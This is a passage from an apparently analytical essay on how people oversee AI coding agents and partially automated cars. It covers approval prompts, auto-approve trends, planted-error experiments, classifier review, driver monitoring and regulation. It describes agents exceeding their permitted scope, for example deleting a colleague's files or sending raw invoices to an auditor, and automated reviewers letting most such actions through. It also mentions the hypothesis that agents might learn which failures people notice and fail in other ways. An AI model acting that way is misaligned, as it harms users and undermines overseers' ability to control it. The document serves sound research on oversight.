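Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They argued that companies were reducing users' actual control over permissions, while frequent prompts created the "appearance" of control. An approval prompt whose outcome a standing rule has already determined would be a clear example.

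### What heavy users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people widen an agent's permissions as they use it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic had not yet released automated review, so no classifier replaced users' own checks.

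Users with more experience also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how users oversee the agent, with new users checking each action beforehand and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. However, the share of sessions without any approval doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users do not intervene.

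The shift to auto-approval could account for the extra interruptions only if users interrupt far more often when they auto-approve. Suppose the interruption rate is fixed for each kind of session, and all sessions have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% of turns while the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions and 21% when they auto-approve. That gap is so large that something else probably changed too. Anthropic suggested that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

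More interruptions also don't necessarily mean more oversight. In a session with approval prompts, rejecting a prompt has much the same effect as interrupting. Users later rejected about 3% of prompts, and at that rate about 9% of turns with three prompts would include a rejection. Experienced users' interruptions may therefore only replace rejections they no longer make.

Not all interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody counted the mistakes that users should have caught, so the logs do not show what share of them users missed.

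Both interpretations also assume that individual users changed, which the figures do not show. Anthropic grouped sessions by how many the user had already had, and people who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up after 30. The study covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, the other 80 never do, and nobody ever changes. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, 16 of the remaining 40 users auto-approve, and the share of auto-approved sessions rises from 20% to 40%.

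Following the same accounts from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise comes from users changing their behavior. Some of that change could still have little to do with trust, because people may have wanted auto-approve from the start and taken a while to set it up.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the more favourable interpretation. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt from novices at the task and about 12 per prompt from experts, whose sessions also succeeded more often. People who let the agent do more before checking in may therefore be supervising the plan instead of the commands, not being careless. But a model rated both expertise and success from the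 same transcripts, and rare disasters would barely change the success rate.

### Commands and plans

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of action prompts. A perfect supervisor would do the same if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users had stopped reading the prompts.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work as a whole, and the user knows best whether that is the work they wanted. It is also easier to reject for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. The contrast with 3% suggests that people engage more with a question when they have an opinion about the answer, but it cannot show how many dangerous commands users let through.

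In Anthropic's two figures, the share of prompts that users approved rose from 93% to 97%. That share should have fallen as standing rules spread if the rules removed the harmless prompts and left the ones worth reading. However, the company did not say whether it counted both figures in the same way, and better agents would also propose fewer commands that deserve a refusal.

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much damage the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review.

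The percentages don't establish that the classifier supervises better than people do in real work, because both are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each setting had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 under manual approval and 3,000 under automated review. There would then be 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under automated review, even though automated review has the lower percentage. Users also chose their own setting at the time, and may have chosen according to how risky the work was.

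It is also unclear how many actions people approved themselves in the manual-approval sessions. About half of the command-line users had standing rules, so some of the harmful commands may have run without a prompt. If so, the 6.3% reflects both how well people review actions and what happens when they stop approving each one.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's August report also describes an experiment that avoids several of these problems. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a study of coding. They worked in a test environment with Claude Code's usual prompts. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then checked whether automated review would have blocked the same commands.

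The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and automated review caught 937 (89.0%). Automated review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow from these counts.

| | Automated review caught it | Automated review missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
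| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at their overall detection rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. They tended to catch the same commands as the classifier, so they were a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

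Human review could still be useful despite the small gain, which was measured in testers who faced a stream of prompts. Someone who sees only the few cases that a classifier flags as doubtful might read them properly.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like an effect of time, since the level of automation stayed the same, but it might partly reflect a change in who was being measured if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, so the decline accounts for only about 12 of the 95 percentage points they missed after 50 or more prompts.

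Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the cause of the decline is uncertain. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on. Then $d'$, which measures how well people tell errors from sound work, would be about 0.9. If they still refused 3% later, $d'$ would have fallen to about 0.2, and they would have almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only 0.5% later, $d'$ would still be about 0.9, and they would only have become less willing to refuse.

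The experiment probably made the testers look worse at oversight than they are at work. The code was not theirs, and they lost nothing if a command destroyed it. Under the earlier model of effort and risk, they had almost no reason to watch closely. They may also have assumed, correctly, that the vendor wouldn't let anything bad happen.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It built the classifier it tested, and it published the experiment to justify a new default that lets its product work longer without stopping. The experiment used only commands that were clearly dangerous. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of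 its defences against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and software packages.

Anthropic's own earlier figures were more modest, with the classifier missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company called automated review "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The testers' results cannot settle whether it is, because nobody ensured that the testers read carefully.

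### Experiments from outside the companies

Independent researchers have found people much better at refusing bad requests in experiments where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day's errands. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

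| Experiment | People approving each action from an ordinary prompt | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

We would expect this order if people stop looking for failures when failures are rare, but the experiments differ in many other ways. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of errands, while Anthropic's testers had to read commands. But Yan's bad requests were mostly mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have wanted them.

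Hossain and colleagues also identified unsafe requests that users cannot detect by reading the approval prompt carefully. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so the user can only recognize the problem by knowing the file's history. When participants could see the user's original instructions and the agent's earlier steps, they approved between 24% and 33% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55% with an ordinary prompt.

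Yan's experiment is a rare test of whether removing harmless prompts makes people better at judging the rest. One group reviewed all 18 actions. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. This second group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed everything. There is no sign that fewer prompts helped, though an 11-minute session with 18 prompts is hardly enough to cause fatigue.

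A third group wrote standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked only about 40% of the bad actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action, after statistical adjustment. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 bad actions that went ahead, so broad permissions were not the main reason. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some members of this group separately after the random assignment had ended, so the difference needs confirmation.

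In an independent test, the automated reviewers did much worse than in Anthropic's experiment. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese agent, on 128 routine operations tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark allowed deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the reviewer allowed it.

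| Agent | Actions beyond the permitted scope | Let through by its reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% |

For 132 of these 143 actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke, so a reviewer could hardly have enforced it. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the reviewers let through 8% to 26% of the same actions. The figures for Claude Code are also rough, because its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

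This qualifies the 89% considerably. Automated review is good at recognising commands that are dangerous in almost any setting, but poor at recognising those that are wrong only because of something the user knows and has not written down. A user who reads the prompt could do better on these commands, because they know whose files are involved. Nobody has yet compared people with automated reviewers on such cases.

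### What programmers say about their own approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. 47.7% believed they read requests carefully.

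One interviewee was worried about the permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another objected to having to click something every ten seconds and sometimes switched the prompts off. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, would not read anything and would only test whether the result worked.

These accounts suggest a reason to interpret the usage logs carefully. If people widen permissions because they have already stopped reading the prompts, users with wider permissions would supervise less closely even though the permissions did not cause their inattention. In that case, requiring them to keep approving every command would not restore their attention.

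Most practitioners still did some checking. In the survey, 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative access. Asked how they oversaw agents, 69.2% said they stopped or redirected them during the work, 52.3% said they checked the results afterwards, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many evidently vary their oversight from task to task.

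Self-reports like these probably overstate how carefully people read prompts, since a person who approves one without reading it may not remember doing so. Participants volunteered, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more willing to take part. The tools and their defaults were also changing while the interviews took place. The interviews are better evidence of why people stop reading prompts than of how many do.

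Salerno and colleagues took them as a warning about systems that learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow in future. If the user gave those approvals because of fatigue or a deadline, the system would permanently allow actions that the user had approved without enough attention.

### Does overseeing agents damage the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues took this concern further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires critical thinking, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the agent is doing, and they argue that extended use of AI weakens all three.

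They also described a feedback loop that could make the damage permanent. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train their models. If a tired overseer approves a plan because its summary is fluent and confident, the approval counts as a success. Training then favours plans that are easy to skim, and later overseers examine those plans even less. This can happen without any developer intending it. An agent might also learn which of its failures people usually notice, and fail in other ways.

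Mitchell and colleagues answered the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argued that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a multi-step plan is under way. They added that agents are improving faster than people can learn their weaknesses. They also answered the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that explanations can be wrong and that tired people don't read them closely.

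The diagnosis fits much of the evidence on approval prompts, but that evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim of lasting damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without new data, and it relies partly on research on other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a session and might disappear after a night's sleep. Lasting damage would appear as a month-to-month decline among rested people, which nobody has measured for agent users. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis that developers could test by checking whether their models' plans become more persuasive as reviewers spend less time on them.

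### Where the comparison with driving works

People who use AI agents face conditions similar to those that weaken drivers' supervision. Failures are rare, and people trust the machine more as it keeps working. In Salerno's survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six levels for coding agents, based partly on the SAE levels. At Level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session and approves risky steps. At Level 4, the person approves only the finished result. More automation in this scheme therefore postpones the user's review but does not end it, whereas a passenger in a Level 4 car may sleep.

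Driving and agent approval differ in time pressure. The driver in San Antonio had about 12 seconds to notice a stopped car, whereas an agent that needs approval waits for it. Anthropic's testers could have studied the dangerous command for as long as they liked, and 86% of them still approved it. Slow reactions cannot explain that. The testers either did not read the command, did not understand it or did not care, so more time to react, which would help a driver, would not help them.

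Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. By a model's estimate, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Someone who finds a failure an hour later can often still restore the old version, so the practitioners who check results at the end are better supervisors than they would be in a car. At that rate, though, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight that nobody can undo.

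Finally, a second system can check an agent more strictly than it could check a car, because false alarms usually do less harm. Automatic emergency braking has to avoid false alarms, which are dangerous at highway speed. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually tries something else. In tests on the company's own traffic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

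A strict check leaves the user with fewer failures to catch, but probably harder ones, as Bainbridge expected of automation in general. It also creates something like the takeover request of a Level 3 car. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and the first prompt may come an hour into work that the user has not followed. Unlike the car, the agent will wait while the user catches up.

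### Two groups at the same level

Anthropic's change of default has created a comparison that research on driving lacks, between people who reached the same level of automation by different paths. People who signed up in the spring of 2026 began by approving each action, and many later moved to automated review, while those who signed up in September could start with automated review.

Comparing earlier users directly with later ones would not be enough, because the earlier users have had more practice and may be keener on new tools. Anthropic could instead give a random half of new accounts the old default for their first month. After both groups had spent the same amount of time under automated review, it could measure how many of the agent's mistakes each group corrected and how carefully they answered when the prompts came back. Anthropic would have enough users for this test, since its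 study of expertise alone covered about 235,000 people.

If the people who started by approving each action later caught more mistakes than those who did not, they would have learned something from the early prompts, even if they soon stopped reading them. If they caught fewer, they might have learned mainly to approve actions without checking them.

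## Measures meant to keep supervisors attentive, and their tests

Millions of people already supervise automation, so the companies that rely on them must decide how to keep them attentive without waiting for an experiment on gradual introduction. Carmakers mostly try to detect and interrupt inattention. Researchers have also tested ways to prevent it, and regulators can delay the next step in automation.

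### Sensors, warnings and lockouts

Driver monitoring systems infer attention from what they can measure. Older systems sense only the driver's hands on the wheel. Camera systems estimate where the head and eyes are pointing, so the driver can let go of the wheel. But a phone held in line with the road can fool the camera, as probably happened in Philadelphia. Neither kind detects daydreaming. Missy Cummings, who researches how people use automation, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can have their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away".

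When a monitor detects a lapse, the car usually escalates its warnings and may finally lock the driver out of the automation, as in the month-long study of new Tesla users. Fewer reminders escalated as the weeks passed, although drivers also learned when the reminders would come. Mueller, who led the study, concluded in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed. The study had no group driving without reminders, and the change was in the behaviour the car measured. Nobody knows whether the drivers would also have caught more failures.

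NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that the first alert and later ones be timed to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. Earlier alerts would shorten the longest lapses, but they would also reach more drivers who are doing nothing wrong, as about half of the first-stage Tesla reminders apparently did. People who get many pointless alerts may learn to silence them without looking up.

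IIHS rates the design of these safeguards. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also let the driver steer along with it, and must not work above 80 mph or with automatic emergency braking switched off. Of 14 systems in cars from model years 2021 to 2024, IIHS rated one acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor.

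| Safeguard | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Driver confirms lane changes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cruise control resumes only when safe | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Driver can steer along with the system | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other safety features must stay on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

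The two acceptable ratings for driver monitoring both went to systems in the Ford Mustang Mach-E. One was BlueCruise, which also got a good rating for its reminders and was in use in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. A monitor can therefore be among the best on the market and still classify a driver who is reading a screen as attentive. The ratings are based on how a system responds when a tester looks away or lets go of the wheel, and they don't measure how many failures its customers miss. To find out whether the ratings predict safety, researchers would have to compare crash rates between well-rated and badly rated systems, which requires mileage figures that carmakers don't publish.

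IIHS was fairly optimistic about improving the safeguards when it published its first ratings. At least one system had done well in each category, so IIHS concluded that solutions already existed and that some needed only a software update (IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). It tested Tesla software that predated the company's largest attempt at such an update.

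### Tesla's recall and the inquiry that followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every US model with Autopilot (recall 23V838), acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA agreed that the warnings and controls were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla's remedy was new software with five changes, listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

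| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers override the steering and don't realise that the car has stopped steering | An optional setting that also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls, such as lights |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
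| Drivers stop supervising later in the drive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Tesla had installed the software on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99%, which is unusually high for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether the software made drivers more attentive.

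NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy's effect in April 2024, on the day it closed the original investigation. Within weeks it had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine (45%) were frontal collisions, six (30%) followed a loss of grip, and in five (25%) the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering. The shares among the 467 earlier crashes were almost identical, at 45%, 31% and 24%. If the remedy had mainly prevented collisions caused by inattention, the frontal share should have fallen. Twenty crashes are too few to rule out such a fall, because the true frontal share could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The shares would also stay the same if the remedy reduced all three kinds of crash by the same proportion.

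When the agency's engineers covered the cabin camera, they could detect no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The first change in the table was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned on this part of the remedy could turn it off again, even while driving.

To check whether crashes had become rarer, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy and the date each car received it. It also asked for each car's record of warnings and suspensions, and the date any owner started using Full Self-Driving. Researchers could use that date to begin reconstructing how a driver reached the current level of automation, which they can't do from crash reports. The 20 crashes are still a small sample, because a fleet that averages anywhere from 12 to 31 crashes over the same distance could plausibly have 20 by chance. NHTSA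 does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### Letting the driver steer

Monitoring checks for the effects of a driver's inactivity rather than trying to reduce it. Some carmakers reduce the inactivity itself with cooperative steering, which lets the driver move the car within its lane while the automation stays on. If steering switches the automation off, as in Autopilot, drivers have a small reason not to intervene, because they will have to switch it back on.

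IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Comparing the four brands in the survey was useful because whether a system allowed hands-free driving did not determine whether it had cooperative steering.

| | Allows cooperative steering | Stops centering the car when the driver steers |
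|---|---|---|
| Hands-free under some conditions | Ford BlueCruise | General Motors Super Cruise |
| Hands on the wheel | Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Tesla Autopilot |

The owners watched three videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own brand. One showed a clear road, another showed the car passing a steady pickup whose trailer touched the lane line, and the third showed it passing a pickup that had been weaving. The share who expected to drive past the steady pickup without touching the wheel was 40% lower among owners of cooperative systems than among the other owners. For the weaving pickup, it was 48% lower. Owners of cooperative systems were also more likely to plan on steering to one side, by 26% for the steady pickup and 29% for the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about what they would do with their hands.

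Most owners of both kinds of system thought that theirs allowed cooperative steering, so the difference in their answers probably did not come from knowing how the car worked. Mueller suggested that the design influences drivers without their noticing. But each combination in the table is a single brand, and Ford and Nissan buyers may be more cautious than Tesla buyers. The percentages are also relative, so 40% less could mean a drop from 50% to 30% or from 5% to 3%, depending on how many of the other owners would keep their hands off.

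More importantly, nobody watched these owners drive. They might not grab the wheel on the road as they said they would, especially without a video to point out the hazard. Researchers could test this by lending the same people two versions of one car that differ only in whether they allow cooperative steering. Cooperative steering is also weaker than the shared control that Abbink recommended, in which the driver steers all the time. With cooperative steering, the driver can steer but doesn't have to, so someone who never touches the wheel gets no practice.

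### Handing the task back

A designer can also return the whole task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a simulated flight in which people steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. All the participants were poor at noticing when the automation failed. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some of them had to monitor the engines manually for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they detected more of its failures than participants who had not done the task manually.

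This is a temporary step down the permission ladder, and it is some of the best evidence that what people did before the current stage affects how they supervise it. The benefit appeared within an hour and a half, but the experiment could not show whether it would last for weeks.

Two driving studies come close to testing whether handing the task back on a schedule keeps people attentive. In the Munich simulator, drivers whose car had handed control back at five points on every trip reacted sooner to an unannounced failure, though they had also learned that the car had limits. In Utah, the researchers told every participant to leave the automation off for one day a week. They did this to measure distraction, and no group went without these days, although adding one would have been an easy way to test the idea.

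Returning the task has a price if the person does it worse than the supervised machine. Take the earlier invented system with one failure per 1,000 miles and a miss rate of 20%, so 0.2 uncaught failures per 1,000 miles. Suppose people drive by hand for a tenth of the distance and make 0.25 comparably serious errors per 1,000 miles. The total risk falls if

$$0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9 \times m < 0.2,$$

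which requires the miss rate $m$ during automated driving to fall only from 20% to below about 19.4%. If people made one serious error per 1,000 miles by hand, $m$ would have to fall to about 11%. Handing the task back therefore suits jobs that people still do nearly as well as the machine. Drivers may also resist, since they bought the automation to avoid driving, and a car that gives back the steering at fixed times will sometimes do so at a bad moment.

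### Practising with failures

Training can expose people to failures before real ones occur. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some had met wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only been told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced the errors checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong one. People can look at more evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion, much as the test-track drivers saw the obstacle and still hit it.

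*Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* (Roberts, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach with partial automation. Learners make mistakes, get an explanation and practise until they master the situation. The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to this programme, to reading a user manual or to a placebo, and then had them drive in a simulator. The 3M group took back control more effectively when the automation reached its limits, and was more aware of its surroundings.

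This test was properly randomised, and the comparison with the manual matters because a manual is what most car buyers get. But with only 36 people divided among three programmes, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both experiments also tested people after training in a setting where they had good reason to expect trouble, whereas a car owner may drive for a year before the first dangerous failure. It is not yet known how fast the effect of the training fades when nothing goes wrong. A repeat test six months later would answer that.

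Training teaches people a system's limits in a more controlled way than using early versions does, because the training's designer chooses which failures they see. It could make introducing the full system in one step less risky for people who never used the simpler versions.

### European approval, one extension at a time

Regulators can decide how quickly people move up the levels. UN Regulation 171 sets rules for driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. European authorities use it when approving these systems for sale. Its scope has been growing, and Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, states that authorities can already approve systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

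Individual approvals have moved faster than the general rules. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, notes that BMW has approval for hands-off motorway driving combined with automated lane changes, and that Ford's BlueCruise got its hands-off approval through Article 39, an exemption in EU law for technology the existing rules don't cover. On 10 April 2026, after 18 months of tests, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for city streets as well as highways (Sterling, Roy and Meijer, 2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning body in Brussels, objected in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appears to go beyond what even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171 would allow.

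If the EU authorises an exemption of this kind, the European Commission must then start adapting the general rules. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* therefore describes the vote on one company's product as in effect a decision about all such systems. An exception that becomes the standard for the next case resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described, except that regulators change the standard deliberately and can demand evidence first.

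Outsiders can't tell how good that evidence is. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that the authority analysed data from cars driven in Europe, collected its own data and continues to monitor the system. But RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). RDW also limited its favourable verdict to "proper use" of the system, and the field studies suggest that proper use declines over weeks. The European version warns inattentive drivers and can temporarily lock them out (Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*). ETSC wanted other countries to wait for safety results from Dutch roads before approving the system.

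Nearly a dozen countries, the most populous of which is Italy, did not wait for EU-wide approval of Tesla's self-driving technology. That approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the responsible committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and that its next meeting has moved from 1 to 15 December. A vote is possible at that meeting, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

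Tesla has already made two changes to FSD. The system has a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which RDW approved and drivers will see on the display and in the manual. Tesla also cut the margin by which the car may exceed speed limits from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, it is about 86% longer at 75 km/h than at 55. The lower cap helps both attentive and inattentive supervisors, because it leaves more time to react and makes a late reaction less harmful. The new name helps only if drivers draw the right conclusion from it, which could be tested by surveying owners before and after the change about what they believe the car can do.

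The European procedure introduces automation in stages, but no published rule makes the next extension depend on how well drivers supervised the automation after the previous one. Regulators could require this, as could companies that widen the permissions of AI agents.

### What designers can do for people who oversee agents

Designers have more freedom with agents than with cars, because most agent tasks can be paused. Mitchell and colleagues listed measures for keeping supervisors attentive, drawn largely from research on other kinds of automation. Some have since been partly tested with agents, and others remain proposals.

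| Measure | Evidence from people overseeing agents |
|---|---|
| Fewer and larger decisions, such as one review of a finished batch of changes | Partial: users reject plans far more often than single actions, but nobody counted missed errors |
| Letting harmless actions run so that fewer prompts remain | Tested once, in a short session, with no sign of a benefit |
| A limited workspace | Partial: it greatly reduces prompts, but its effect on attention is unmeasured |
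| Showing the agent's earlier steps beside each request | Tested once: people approved fewer unsafe requests |
| Stricter review of irreversible actions | Proposed, with some products applying versions of it |
| Planted errors | Used to measure supervisors, proposed as a way to keep them alert |
| Rotation, enforced breaks and practice without AI | Proposed |

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all its changes at once. The reviewer can see how the changes fit together, which is hard to do from thirty separate prompts. But a reviewer who skims a large batch can miss many problems, so batches should be small enough to read. Batch review works only for changes that someone can undo.

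Mitchell and colleagues proposed action gating, in which the agent must get explicit verification before a consequential step and may have to offer several options instead of a single recommendation. A related idea asks people to write down their own decision before they see the agent's. Both take time, and the inventory cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that markets its agents on speed has little reason to add steps that its customers will try to switch off.

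A limited workspace works without the user's attention as long as the agent stays inside it. The general principle is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a consensus document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They also list human oversight, and warn that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably in maturity. People adapt to tight limits by making exceptions, like the OpenAI users who let every Python command run outside the sandbox. A workspace that the agent rarely needs to leave will probably remain more effective than a stricter one that keeps interrupting people.

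Rotation moves people between tasks before they tire, or divides long-running work into shifts for several people. It should help with the decline that Anthropic's testers showed within a session, if fatigue causes it. But a fresh reviewer doesn't know what the agent has been doing. The plant operators Bainbridge described solved this problem by arriving early. Handovers could reduce reviewers' understanding more than rest improves it.

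Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill needed to judge the agent's work, but the Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to expect only limited benefit. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations unaided, far more practice than any employer is likely to schedule, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the software caused that fall, practice may help most with tasks that people would otherwise stop doing altogether.

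Companies can also monitor the overseers. Mitchell and colleagues suggested tracking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledged that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that once people know a measure counts, they will find ways to improve their results, for instance by leaving a prompt open for a minute before clicking. Planted errors are harder to game because the person has to find them.

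### A release rule with planted errors

Suppose a company's staff approve an agent's actions, and the company wants to give the agent more permissions only if supervision is good enough at present. Careful audits have found 5 failures per 1,000 actions. The company will accept at most 0.6 uncaught failures per 1,000, so the rule is

$$f \times m < 0.6,$$

and with $f$ at 5, the miss rate $m$ must be below 12%. The company plants 100 known errors among the agent's requests, blocks them from running whatever the staff answer, and counts how many the staff catch.

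They catch 90 of the 100 planted errors. The estimated miss rate is therefore 10%, which gives 0.5 uncaught failures per 1,000 actions and seems to satisfy the rule. But another 100 planted errors would have given a somewhat different count, so the table shows the 95% confidence interval for several possible results.

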